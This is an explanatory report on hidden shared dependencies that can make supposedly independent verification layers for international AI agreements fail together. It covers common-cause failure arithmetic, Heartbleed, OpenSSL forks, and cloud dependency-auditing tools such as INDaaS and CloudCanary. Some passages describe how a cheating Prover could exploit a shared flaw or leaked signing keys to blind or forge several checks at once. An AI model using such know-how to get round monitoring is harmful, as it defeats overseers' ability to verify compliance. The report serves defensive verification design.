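# Hidden shared dependencies in verification software and hardware that looks diverse

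## How separate checks on AI can depend on the same part

A shared dependency is a part, text or service that two or more supposedly separate systems rely on. For example, a hospital may pay two internet providers so that it always has a connection, then discover that both rent the same cable. If that cable breaks, both connections fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. The same can happen to systems for checking compliance with international agreements on AI, because most proposals rely on several separate checks, and the makers of software and chips routinely reuse each other's work.

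States want to check AI agreements for the same reason they have wanted to check arms treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma: both sides might gain from restraint, but neither will hold back if it cannot tell whether the other is doing so. The paper notes that new ways of checking missiles late in the Cold War widened the political options and eventually made the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. The literature calls the party whose AI activity is checked the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. A Prover can be a company or a government, and a Verifier can be a rival government or an international body. Under a mutual agreement, each state may have to play both roles.

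Satellites and spies can help find a data centre, but they do not reliably reveal what its chips are computing. The Verifier needs devices on the Prover's premises, or access to the Prover's staff, to learn that, and the Prover has plenty of opportunity to interfere with either. Harack and colleagues assume that every verification tool is imperfect, so states will often have to combine several. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add a practical reason not to rely on one tool. Engineers typically cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and if AI chips have bad security features, millions of them might need replacing, which could leave a Verifier with only one check unable to verify anything for a long time.

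### The six layers

Baker and colleagues wrote their paper at RAND, a US policy research organisation, as a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review. They split the Verifier's job into four questions. Did the Prover really run the AI training or deployment that it declared? Do the declared models, data and code meet the rules? Are the known data centres doing anything large on the side? Is the Prover hiding other data centres? A verification layer is a set of similar mechanisms with one mechanism for each question, so a complete layer could check compliance on its own. Baker and colleagues describe six:

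1. Security features inside the AI chips. A feature named secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software then signs records of the work the chip has done. A signed statement by hardware about the software it is running is an attestation.
2. Network taps, which are devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The Verifier compares the sample with what the Prover declared.
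3. Analog sensors, such as power meters. The Verifier re-runs random pieces of the declared work on trusted chips, and checks whether the declared work accounts for the power that the data centre drew.
4. Whistleblower programmes, in which the Prover's employees meet the Verifier in private at regular intervals.
5. Interviews, in which employees may give away a violation without meaning to.
6. National intelligence work, including human sources, intercepted signals and hacking.

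The abstract describes these as "six largely independent verification approaches with substantial redundancy". The claim rests on how Baker and colleagues sorted the mechanisms. They listed those that looked plausibly robust, then divided them into sets that overlap as little as possible, each with its own assumptions and trade-offs. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on a single idea, and some pairs do look independent. A power meter and a whistleblower, for example, mostly fail for different reasons.

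But the exercise sorts checks by method, so a network tap and a power meter count as different even if both run the same operating system and sign their readings with the same code. In an appendix, Baker and colleagues accept that many of the technical mechanisms face shared security challenges, and suggest that shared solutions, including open-source components, may help. They also suggest running the same computation on devices from several suppliers, but claim only that this would expose backdoors whose activation wasn't coordinated. Harack and colleagues describe two technical approaches as independent because each has a different root of trust (the part of a chip that the security of the rest depends on), although both would need the same neutral data centre.

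### Four kinds of shared part

The most familiar shared dependency is the library, ready-made code that other programs call for a routine job. Two weather apps from competing companies may draw their maps with the same library, and a bug in it can spoil both maps. Heartbleed, a flaw in a single encryption library, affected many vendors' products at once in 2014.

A reference implementation is example code published with a standard to show how the standard should work. Vendors often copy it. For instance, two makers of wireless headphones might copy the same sample routine for pairing with a phone. Each may treat the routine as its own code, and a search for outside components would miss it.

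Chip makers reuse circuit designs much as programmers reuse software libraries. An IP core (IP stands for "intellectual property") is a ready-made circuit design that a chip maker licenses or takes from an open project to build into its own chip. Phones from rival brands commonly contain processor cores designed by one British company, Arm.

Products that follow the same standard can share a flaw even if they have no code or circuitry in common. Early Wi-Fi routers followed a standard that prescribed the WEP encryption scheme. WEP's design was weak, and researchers broke it in 2001. It made little difference which company had made a router or how carefully its engineers had written the software.

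A product can contain shared components that its maker doesn't know about. Some are direct dependencies, which the maker chose, while others are transitive dependencies, which came in through another component. For example, the maker of a power meter for an AI data centre might choose a package for sending readings over a network. That package contains an encryption library, which uses a small routine for reading digital certificates. The maker may never have heard of the routine. Another company might build a network tap with a different package and a different encryption library that uses the same certificate routine. A flaw in the routine would then affect both devices, even though the two companies chose no components in common.

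Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, draw this pattern as a graph of one computer. In their toy example, one application calls a library function directly, and another calls it through a function in a second library. The shared function then calls the operating system. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a function through whatever calls it, so a flaw in the shared function exposes both applications.

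They then used such graphs to simulate attacks on whole networks. They call the variety that comes from competing vendors, as with rival web browsers, "natural diversity". In the simulations, diversity did not always improve security, because its effect depended heavily on how vulnerable the different versions were. Assuming that the versions had independent vulnerabilities also made the attacker's task look harder than it was. Because these results come from simulations rather than measurements of real products, they are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

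### What sharing costs

Suppose three layers monitor the same Prover and each misses 10% of violations. If they miss for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 2 of each layer's 10 percentage points come from a single part that all three contain.

- The shared part fails 2% of the time, and all three layers then miss together. This contributes 0.02.
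- In the other 98% of cases, each layer can still miss for reasons of its own. To keep each layer's total at 10%, the chance of that must be (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.0816.
- All three miss for their own separate reasons with probability 0.98 × 0.0816³, or about 0.0005.
- The sum is about 0.0205, or 2.05%.

The joint miss rate is about twenty times higher than it would be for independent layers. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference, because each still misses exactly 10%.

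These figures are illustrative. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attack, so there are no real miss rates to use, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Six independent layers with the same 10% miss rate would all miss a violation one time in a million. Adding three more layers that contain the shared part would lower the joint miss rate only from 2.05% to 2%. Removing the part from one of the original three layers would lower it to about 0.27%, because that layer would still catch nine in ten violations when the shared part fails.

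The calculation also optimistically assumes that failures happen by chance. A Prover that knows of a flaw in the shared part can exploit it every time. The 2% is then better read as the chance that the Prover has found such a flaw, and if it has, the three layers may miss every violation it commits.

Reliability engineers use a standard measure for this. The beta factor is the fraction of a system's failures that come from a cause common to all copies. If a component's total failure rate is Q, and the common-cause part of it is Q<sub>C</sub>, then β = Q<sub>C</sub> / Q. In the example, beta is 2 points out of 10, or 20%. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, use a pairwise version of it to put 31 failure models on a common footing in their experiments on repair policies for networks. Repeating the earlier calculation with other values of beta, again for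 three layers that each miss 10% of violations, gives:

| Beta factor | All three layers miss | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | the same |
| 1% | 0.20% | about 2 times |
| 10% | 1.07% | about 11 times |
| 20% | 2.05% | about 20 times |

Even a beta of 1% roughly doubles the joint miss rate.

Much of the thinking about common-cause failures comes from nuclear power. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, breaks such a failure into a failure cause and a coupling factor, the condition that lets one cause affect several components. Analysts can estimate beta by scoring a system on attributes known to prevent these failures, then adding or multiplying the scores. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a French study of plant control systems, states that common-cause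 failures defeat redundancy, and that diversity reduces them but never eliminates them.

In AI verification, a shared library or IP core would be a coupling factor, and it can be inside products from any number of companies. Different vendor names are therefore not evidence of a low beta, and neither are good test results for each product. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that analysts generally know a lot about how often a component fails in total but very little about how often several fail together. Borrowing a beta from ordinary industrial equipment would also be risky, because a cheating Prover, unlike the owner of such equipment, wants all the copies to fail on the same day.

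Two checks can have a coupling factor without sharing a component. For example, whistleblower programmes and interviews could both fail if the Prover confines a violation to a small group of loyal, closely watched people, and a search for shared parts would not find this weakness.

### Missed violations and false alarms

A shared part can cause the Verifier to miss violations, and it can cause several layers to report a violation that never happened. These two failures need different remedies.

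A shared fault is worse when nobody notices it. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) models safety systems with several channels and classifies their dangerous failures by whether they are found by automatic diagnostics, by a periodic test, or only when the system fails to respond to a real emergency. Each class has its own beta factor. The same distinction is useful for checks on AI. If a fault in shared code silences every network tap and sensor, the Verifier at least knows that it cannot see and can demand an explanation. If the fault lets the Prover feed all of them believable false records, the diagnostics may look perfect, and when a violation occurs, the equivalent of the real emergency, no layer reports it.

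False alarms caused by a shared part are harmful because they look like agreement between independent layers. If the taps and the power meters use the same timekeeping code and it slips by an hour, the Prover's honest declarations will match neither record. A Verifier that believes the two layers are independent then has good reason to treat the second mismatch as confirmation of the first. The earlier arithmetic also applies to false alarms. If each of three layers raises a false alarm in 10% of checks, all three do so together in 0.1% of checks when they are independent, but in 2.05% when 2 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared part.

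Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe ways a Verifier could respond to ambiguous findings. It could request clarification, conduct focused investigations, inspect more intrusively, or demand that the Prover switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters, which they warn could have a high economic cost. Agreement among three layers would push the Verifier towards the more severe responses, even if all three had made the same mistake.

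If the Verifier acts only when every layer raises an alarm, it will have fewer false alarms, but one layer that misses a violation is enough to hide it. If it acts on any single alarm, three independent layers that each have a 10% false alarm rate will produce at least one false alarm in about 27% of checks.

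## Heartbleed, 2014: one library in many vendors' products

Web browsers, mail programs and many connected devices use TLS (Transport Layer Security), a protocol that encrypts data sent over the internet. OpenSSL is a free library that handles TLS for other programs. In 2014, the popular web servers Apache and Nginx relied on it, as did database software, office phones and firewalls.

Vendors had good reasons to use OpenSSL. It was free, ran on many kinds of computer and still supported the encryption methods that older equipment needed. Encryption code is also hard to get right, and *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) cites the common advice that programmers should not write their own. That advice was sensible for each vendor, but it led competitors to use the same library.

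### The missing length check

TLS has an optional feature, the heartbeat, that lets one computer check that the other end of a connection is still there. The first computer sends a short message and a number giving its length, and the other computer sends the message back. For example, a request might contain the word "bird" and the number 4, and the reply would contain "bird".

OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a single letter but state a length of 65,535 bytes. OpenSSL would then copy 65,535 bytes from its memory, starting at that letter, and send them back. The extra bytes were whatever the program had stored nearby, which could include passwords, other users' data or the server's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues explain in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations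 in the Wake of Heartbleed* that attackers could not choose which part of the memory they received. But they could repeat the request as often as they liked, and OpenSSL kept no log of heartbeat messages.

OpenSSL 1.0.1 introduced the flaw in March 2012, and no one reported it for two years. A Google engineer and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it independently, less than two weeks apart. On 7 April 2014 the OpenSSL project released a fix, a simple check that discards any request whose stated length is greater than its actual length.

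### How many websites were vulnerable

Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet for the flaw and reported the results in *The Matter of Heartbleed*. They sent servers an empty heartbeat request with a stated length of zero. Under the standard, a TLS library should drop such a request, but the flawed versions of OpenSSL replied with a few bytes of random padding, so the scan could identify vulnerable servers without reading their memory.

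Their first scan of the million most popular websites came two days after the announcement, when many operators had already installed the fix. Of the sites that used HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, 11% were still vulnerable. Durumeric and colleagues had to estimate how many had been vulnerable at the start:

- For the upper limit, they found that 60% of HTTPS sites supported the heartbeat, and that 91% of those ran web server software known to use OpenSSL's flawed versions. Multiplying the two gives about 55%.
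- Some of those sites may have had an older, safe version of OpenSSL. For the lower limit, they counted only sites that supported newer forms of TLS, which OpenSSL had gained in the same release as the heartbeat. In an earlier survey 32.6% of sites did so, and 72.7% of those ran the affected server software, which gives about 24%.

"The Matter of Heartbleed" estimates that 24% to 55% of popular HTTPS sites were vulnerable, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited sites. Codenomicon had suggested 66%, but that was just the combined market share of Apache and Nginx.

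The scanner had a bug that recorded a server as safe if the test timed out. Durumeric and colleagues put the resulting false negative rate at 6.5% to 10.5%. A tool that looks for shared parts should have a separate result for "could not tell".

### The same flaw from competing vendors

The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that helps vendors handle newly discovered flaws, kept a public list of who had shipped the faulty code. CERT Coordination Center's *OpenSSL TLS heartbeat extension read overflow discloses sensitive information* (2014) has 99 vendor entries, of which 43 are "affected", 13 "not affected" and 43 "unknown". Many of the affected vendors were direct competitors, and the device survey by Durumeric and colleagues adds more:

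| Market | Competitors with vulnerable products | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Network and security equipment | Cisco, Juniper, F5, Fortinet, WatchGuard | CERT Coordination Center |
| Security software | McAfee, Symantec, Sophos | CERT Coordination Center |
| Linux systems | Red Hat, Ubuntu, Debian | CERT Coordination Center |
| Printers | Dell, Lexmark, Brother, HP | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Network storage | QNAP, Synology, D-Link, Western Digital | Durumeric and colleagues |
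| Security cameras | Hikvision, Swann | Durumeric and colleagues |

By July 2014 the security firm Secunia had recorded 590 vulnerable products from 100 vendors, according to its research director, Lindgaard, in *1 Heartbleed vulnerability, 600 products, 100 vendors*.

Durumeric and colleagues also found the flaw in American firewalls, firewalls from the Chinese vendor TOPSEC, a management tool used by Russian internet providers, and a brand of power monitor. Two rival states that each bought equipment from their own suppliers could therefore have ended up with the same faulty code.

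The vendor list probably understates how many vendors were affected, because "unknown" often meant only that a vendor had not replied. Barracuda and D-Link are listed as "unknown", but Durumeric and colleagues found vulnerable devices from both.

### Where separate code helped

Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, not in the TLS protocol. Other TLS libraries, including GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS, either rejected the malformed requests or did not support the heartbeat. Microsoft's web server, IIS, used Microsoft's own TLS implementation and was also unaffected. A company that ran one web server on OpenSSL and another on Microsoft's code would have kept one of them safe from the bug.

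This is good evidence that separate implementations can prevent a common-mode failure. The other libraries helped because their flaws were different, not necessarily because they were better written. Blessing and colleagues counted 43 published vulnerabilities in GnuTLS and 40 in NSS between 2010 and 2020. In 2020 GnuTLS had a serious flaw that let eavesdroppers decrypt traffic.

Two details make the protection look less complete. Durumeric and colleagues found 195 sites that ran Microsoft's server but were vulnerable because their operators had put a product containing OpenSSL in front of it to handle the encryption. And SUSE, m0n0wall and EfficientIP, all on the CERT list, escaped only because they shipped versions of OpenSSL from before the heartbeat existed. They still shared a library with the affected vendors, so they were not independent, and a flaw in older code could have hit them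 as well. The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015) reports that another OpenSSL flaw, in June 2014, led to patches for 800 products, more than Heartbleed did.

### Why vendors took weeks to find it

Most vendors had no ready list of which products contained which version of OpenSSL. Lindgaard describes development, product and IT teams searching through their code to find out. Cisco and Juniper learned about the flaw only when it became public, although a few large internet companies had received advance notice.

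About two weeks after the announcement, Cisco had confirmed around 44 vulnerable products and was still checking around 68, Lindgaard told The Register (*Fixing OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw will take MONTHS, warns Secunia*, 2014). Only four seemed to have patches. Cisco was one of the more open companies, while other vendors put the information in small notices on download pages or behind a password. Secunia's count was then 218 products from 46 vendors, well under half of what it would reach by July.

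Cisco (2014) published 27 versions of its advisory between 9 April and 29 October, and the changes give some idea of why the search was slow:

- The answer depended on the exact version. Release 10.0 of its phone-call manager was vulnerable, while 9.1(2) and earlier releases were not.
- First answers could be wrong. Cisco listed one of its virtual switches as vulnerable, then found on a second look that no published release contained the flaw.
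- The flaw could come back. In October, six months after the fix, Cisco added a newly released product version to the vulnerable list.

Some copies of OpenSSL were also well hidden. Cisco sold small indoor phone masts that downloaded recovery software during activation or repair. A script in that software started a download tool named cURL, which used OpenSSL. An inspector who examined only the mast's own storage would have missed this transitive dependency. Little was at risk, because cURL's memory held no private keys.

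Version numbers were not always reliable either. According to the CERT list, the makers of Nginx replaced the OpenSSL inside version 1.4.7 for Windows without changing Nginx's version number, so two copies of "1.4.7" could differ in whether they were vulnerable. An add-on for Apache had its own copy of OpenSSL, which stayed vulnerable after an operator updated the main one. Vendors faced much the same search in 2021 with Log4Shell.

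### Keys that nobody replaced

Installing the fix stopped the leak but did not protect keys that had already been stolen. A server's certificate ties its private key to the site's name, so anyone who has stolen the key can impersonate the site. Because an attack left no trace in OpenSSL's logs, operators had to assume that someone might have their keys. The safe response was to create a new key, obtain a new certificate and revoke the old one.

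Most operators did not replace and revoke their certificates promptly. Zhang and colleagues found that three weeks after the announcement, operators still had to replace over 73% of the vulnerable certificates and revoke over 87%. Durumeric and colleagues followed the sites that were still vulnerable two days after the announcement. Within a month, 73% of them had the fix, but only about 10% had a new certificate. Of the sites that did replace the certificate, 14% kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless.

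The same would be true of devices that sign records for a Verifier. If a shared library leaked their signing keys, a Prover could go on forging readings after every device had received the fix.

### Forks and code families

*The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had no full-time developers and its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support software the internet depends on. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members.

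Others preferred to replace OpenSSL, and this disagreement bears on whether one well-funded library is safer than several. Two groups forked OpenSSL, meaning that they copied its code and developed their copies separately. The team behind the OpenBSD operating system created LibreSSL, and Google created BoringSSL for its own products. OpenSSL had itself begun in 1998 as a fork of an earlier library, SSLeay.

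A fork has a new name and new maintainers, but at first nearly all of its code comes from the original. It belongs to the same code family, meaning a component together with its forks and copies, any of which may carry the same flaw under a different name. Both teams deleted a lot of code before release, and Blessing and colleagues used this to measure how much risk the forks had inherited. They took 59 vulnerabilities that were in OpenSSL when the teams copied it in April 2014 but became known only after both forks had appeared, and checked whether each fork still contained them.

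| Fork | OpenSSL code removed | Inherited flaws still present |
|---|---|---|
| LibreSSL | 22% | 44 of 59 (75%) |
| BoringSSL | 70% | 35 of 59 (59%) |

Since 44 + 35 is 20 more than 59, at least 20 of the flaws must have been in both forks as well as in OpenSSL. If a buyer had chosen three devices with three differently named libraries in mid-2014, all three would have shared at least 20 unknown flaws. The forks became safer where their teams had deleted the faulty code.

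Most of this was missing from public records. The US National Vulnerability Database, the standard catalogue of software flaws, listed six vulnerabilities for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL from 2010 to 2020. Blessing and colleagues judged the database "wholly inaccurate" for this purpose and went through the forks' change records and source code themselves. An auditor who only looked up each library by name would have concluded that the three had very little in common.

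Related codebases do become less alike over time. By the time of their study, Blessing and colleagues knew of no pre-fork flaw discovered after 2016. Each team has also written new code, with new mistakes. In November 2022, for example, OpenSSL fixed two serious flaws that existed only in its 3.0 series, so products using older versions or either fork were unaffected.

### OpenSSL's record since Heartbleed

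Walden counted 64 vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL in the roughly sixteen years before Heartbleed, 91 from 2014 to 2016, and 22 from 2017 to 2019. The jump after Heartbleed mostly reflects closer inspection, since only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. OpenSSL's developers simplified the code, required reviews of every change and added more automated tests. The average severity of the vulnerabilities fell from 5.63 to 4.18 on a ten-point scale.

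That fall is encouraging, but Heartbleed scored only 5.0 on the same scale. The basic score measures what a flaw lets an attacker do, not how many products contain it, so it is a poor measure of common-mode risk.

Walden's figures end in 2019 and Blessing and colleagues' end in 2020, so neither set can show whether the improvement lasted until 2026. Even a low count of reported vulnerabilities since then would be weak evidence of safety. Before Heartbleed, people reported an average of only four a year in OpenSSL, largely because few were looking.

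## Auditing redundant cloud services for shared parts, 2014 to 2020

Vendors began searching their products for OpenSSL only after Heartbleed was public. Six months later, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014) at Yale University and Bell Labs published a way to look for shared parts before any of them fails, in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*. They designed their system, INDaaS, for cloud computing, where companies rent computers and storage from large providers.

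Some customers rent from two cloud providers so that their service survives if one goes down. Apple's iCloud, for example, used both Amazon and Microsoft. But customers can't see what the two clouds share, because providers keep details such as their power sources secret. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015), the doctoral thesis that describes INDaaS in full, gives the example of a storm in Dublin that knocked out a local power source and its backup generator. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region were both down for many hours.

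Shared parts can also undermine redundancy within one provider. In one Amazon outage, a bug in a data collection program on a single storage server disabled a whole storage service. Some customers had deliberately spread their applications over several virtual machines, but the applications still went down because all of the machines used that service.

### Building a fault graph

The customer first tells INDaaS which systems are meant to back each other up and which programs on them matter. Existing tools on each server then collect three kinds of record:

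- **Network:** NSDMiner watches traffic to work out which switches and routers a server's data passes through.
- **Hardware:** HardwareLister records the server's processor, disks and other physical parts.
- **Software:** apt-rdepends lists the packages that each program needs, including transitive dependencies.

INDaaS turns these records into a fault graph, a diagram based on safety engineers' fault trees that shows how failures of small parts combine to bring down the whole service. AND gates and OR gates connect the parts. An AND gate passes a failure upwards only if everything below it has failed, while an OR gate passes it upwards if anything below it has.

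The top of the graph represents the failure of the whole service. Below it, an AND gate joins the redundant servers, because the service survives if any one of them works. Each server has an OR gate, because a network, hardware or software failure is enough to stop it. If a server has two network paths, an AND gate joins the paths, and an OR gate joins the devices along each path. All the software packages go under OR gates, which treats a failure in any package as enough to stop the server.

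### Finding and ranking risk groups

A risk group is a set of components whose joint failure brings down every redundant system. It is minimal if removing any component from it would leave a set that no longer does so. For a small example, suppose two servers hold copies of the same data. Server 1 depends on disk 1 and a switch, and server 2 depends on disk 2 and the same switch. The minimal risk groups can be worked out by hand:

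1. Server 1 fails if {disk 1} or {switch} fails.
2. Server 2 fails if {disk 2} or {switch} fails.
3. The service fails only if both servers do, so combine each group for server 1 with each group for server 2. This gives {disk 1, disk 2}, {disk 1, switch}, {switch, disk 2} and {switch}.
4. Discard any group that contains a smaller one. Only {switch} and {disk 1, disk 2} remain.

The customer paid for a second server so that no single failure could stop the service, but {switch} is a risk group of one.

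INDaaS can rank the groups by size, which puts the switch first. If failure probabilities are available, it can also rank them by their share of the total risk. Zhai works through an example with a graph of the same shape. Applied here, its probabilities are 0.1 for disk 1, 0.2 for the switch and 0.3 for disk 2. The service fails with probability 0.2 + (0.1 × 0.3) − (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.224, where the last term avoids double-counting the case in which all three fail. The switch's relative importance is 0.2 / 0.224, or about 0.89, and that of the two disks together is about 0.13.

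Server 1 fails with probability 0.28 and server 2 with probability 0.44. If these failures were independent, both servers would fail with probability 0.28 × 0.44, or about 0.123, but the shared switch nearly doubles that probability.

Zhai also gives sample records for two servers that run the same database and query program. Applying the four steps to them gives nine minimal risk groups. Four of these have only one member, either a switch or one of three software libraries. The servers also use the same models of processor and disk, but INDaaS doesn't identify either as shared because each hardware entry begins with the server's name. Treating them as separate is reasonable for wear, since one disk can break while the other keeps working, but it would hide a processor design flaw that affects both servers.

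### Exact search and random sampling

The exact method repeats the combining step at every AND gate, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. INDaaS therefore offers a faster alternative based on random sampling. In each round, it flips a coin for every component to decide whether that component has failed, then works up the graph to determine whether the service fails. If it does, INDaaS records the set of failed components as a risk group.

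The example with the switch and two disks has eight equally likely outcomes. Five of them bring the service down, but only two of those five are minimal risk groups. The other three include at least one failed part that wasn't needed to cause the outage.

Zhai calculates how many rounds it takes on average to find every group in a chosen set. If any three of five components must fail, for instance, finding all ten minimal groups takes about 94 rounds. With the number of groups held fixed, the figure doubles for each component added, so the formula offers little reassurance about a data centre with thousands of parts. The case for sampling large systems rests on experiments with simulated data centres:

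| Devices | Method | Time | Minimal risk groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,176 | Exact | 1,046 minutes | All |
| 4,176 | Sampling, one million rounds | 90 minutes | 92% |
| 30,528 | Exact | About 40 hours | All |
| 30,528 | Sampling | Under 3 hours | About 90% |

The 40-hour figure comes from the conference slides of Zhai and colleagues. The percentages weight every group equally, although missing a single shared switch would matter far more than missing an unlikely combination of four parts.

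### Comparing lists that firms keep secret

The audits described so far require one auditor to see all the records, which competing cloud providers are unlikely to allow. General cryptographic techniques can compute on data without revealing it, but Zhai found them impractical even for lists of a few hundred components.

INDaaS instead uses a narrower technique, private set intersection cardinality. In ordinary private set intersection, as NIST's *Private Set Intersection (PSI) and other Private Set Operations (PSO)* defines it, two parties learn which items they have in common and nothing about the rest. In the cardinality version, they learn only how many items they share.

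The method needs encryption that gives the same result whatever order the firms apply their keys in. A toy version raises a number to the power of a secret key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose a component's number is 2, firm A's key is 3 and firm B's key is 5. If A goes first, 2³ is 8, and 8⁵ leaves a remainder of 16. If B goes first, 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 9, and 9³ also leaves 16. Real keys are far longer; Zhai's tests used 1,024-bit keys.

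The comparison then works like this:

1. The firms agree on standard names for components.
2. Each firm converts its component names into numbers, encrypts them, shuffles the list and passes it to the next firm.
3. The next firm adds its own layer of encryption, shuffles again and passes the list on, until every firm has encrypted every list.
4. The firms compare the finished lists and count the matches. A library that two of them use appears as the same scrambled number in both lists, but neither firm can tell which library it is.

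Each firm learns how many components the firms' lists share and how many distinct components they contain in total. The customer receives only a ranking of possible provider combinations. This protects the firms' secrets but also prevents anyone from learning which shared part to replace.

The ranking uses Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists. For lists A and B, this is J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The slides have an example with three clouds:

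- Cloud A uses internet provider A and power sources A and B.
- Cloud B uses internet provider B and power sources A and B.
- Cloud C uses internet provider B and power source C.

Clouds A and B share two of four distinct items, so their similarity is 0.5. Clouds B and C share one of four, which gives 0.25. Clouds A and C share none and score 0, so they are the best pair.

A low similarity score is less reassuring when the component lists are long. Suppose two firms each list 1,000 components and share only one. Their similarity is 1/1,999, or about 0.0005, but if that component is the only power source for both, its failure takes down both clouds. A firm could also lower the score by padding its list with irrelevant parts.

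For very long lists, INDaaS can estimate the similarity from a sample chosen with hash functions, which are formulas that turn each item into a number. The expected error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of functions. Even with 10,000 functions, the error would be around 0.01, about twenty times the true similarity in this case.

### Three small case studies

Zhai tested INDaaS on one network, one set of machines and one set of programs.

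The network test used the layout of a real data centre and a hypothetical service with copies in two racks. Of 190 possible pairs of racks, only 27 had no unexpected risk group, so an operator choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking such a pair. INDaaS recommended racks 5 and 29 after a million rounds of sampling. A separate calculation, which gave every network device a 10% chance of failure, confirmed that this pair was the least likely to fail.

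For the hardware test, Zhai built a small cloud with four servers and four switches. The database ran on two virtual machines for redundancy, but the cloud's automatic placement software had put both on the same physical server. INDaaS identified that server and one switch as risk groups of size one. Zhai then followed the audit's recommendation and moved the database to two different servers.

The software test used the private method on four databases, with each one standing in for a different cloud provider:

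| Pair | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| MongoDB and CouchDB | 0.14 |
| MongoDB and Redis | 0.15 |
| Riak and CouchDB | 0.21 |
| Riak and Redis | 0.29 |
| Redis and CouchDB | 0.35 |
| Riak and MongoDB | 0.51 |

Riak and MongoDB are separate products, but about half of the distinct packages they depended on were common to both. Zhai cites a convention that treats a similarity of 0.75 or more as significant. None of these pairs reaches that threshold, which suggests that it is far too lenient for redundant systems.

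The private comparison was fast, taking each firm about 200 seconds with three firms and 100,000 components each. The case studies were small and partly artificial, so they provide little evidence of how often real services have hidden shared parts, though better evidence came in 2020.

### RepAudit and CloudCanary

INDaaS was awkward to use for anything beyond its built-in reports, and its exact search was slow. *An Auditing Language for Preventing Correlated Failures in the Cloud* (Zhai, Piskac and colleagues, 2017) introduced RepAudit to address both problems. An administrator writes a few lines of code to find the most dangerous risk groups, the chance of total failure or the best server for an extra copy. Listing the top 20 risk groups with INDaaS took 80 times as many lines of code as with RepAudit.

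RepAudit rewrites the fault graph as a logical formula that is true whenever the service fails. It gives each component a weight and uses a MaxSAT solver, a program for large logical puzzles, to find the set of failures with the lowest total weight that makes the formula true. It then rules out that set and repeats the search. If every component has a weight of 1, the set with the lowest total weight is the smallest risk group. To find the most likely group, RepAudit bases the weights on logarithms of the failure probabilities, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities.

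RepAudit found the top 20 risk groups among 30,528 devices within 20 minutes. But the prototype collected only network dependencies, so it would have missed a shared library.

The next problem was that cloud services keep changing, so an audit may no longer be accurate after an update. *Check before You Change* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure of 58 network updates a week at Google. In its example, a routine configuration change moves one server's traffic from its own core router to the one the other server already uses. The service now has a single point of failure, although nobody has added or removed any equipment.

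CloudCanary re-audits a cloud service after each update. During the first audit, it stores the risk groups and a digital fingerprint for every part of the service's fault graph. When an update changes the graph, CloudCanary uses the fingerprints to identify the unchanged parts, analyses only the new ones, and combines the results with the stored risk groups. It can re-audit a service with 1,183,360 components in under 8 minutes, whereas INDaaS took about four days to audit a service of that size.

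Zhai and colleagues also emulated a week with 52 updates on a data centre with 27,648 servers. CloudCanary finished every audit before the next update arrived, taking 5.23 minutes on average. INDaaS finished only one of the 52 audits in time, and RepAudit finished two. RepAudit also sacrificed accuracy for speed, correctly identifying only 68% of the top 50 risk groups on the largest of three test systems.

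CloudCanary scored 100% in the same tests, but the score only measures agreement with the exact answer for the fault graph it was given. A shared cable missing from the graph would also be missing from that answer.

CloudCanary can also suggest repairs. An operator might require every risk group to contain more than five components and allow CloudCanary to move copies of the service between servers. In one test, Zhai and colleagues applied the suggested changes and then killed four components at random, and the service never failed. Four failures should not bring down the service if every risk group has at least six members, so the test checks the fault graph more than it checks how the service would cope with a disaster.

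The most convincing results come from more than 300 real updates at a major cloud provider, whose operators reviewed the top five risk groups for each update:

- **Small software services:** CloudCanary found more than 50 risk groups, and the operators confirmed that 96% of them could cause joint failures. One update had sent all requests through an authentication service on a single machine.
- **Power:** It found more than 10, all of them genuine. Over 30% had already caused downtime.
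- **Network:** It found more than 30, again all genuine. Several data centres in one city, for instance, used the same bundles of optical fibre.

The operators were trained in reliability, but more than half of these risk groups were new to them. The review could reveal false alarms but not how many risk groups CloudCanary had missed, because no one had a complete list of the provider's shared parts.

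### Incomplete lists and inconsistent names

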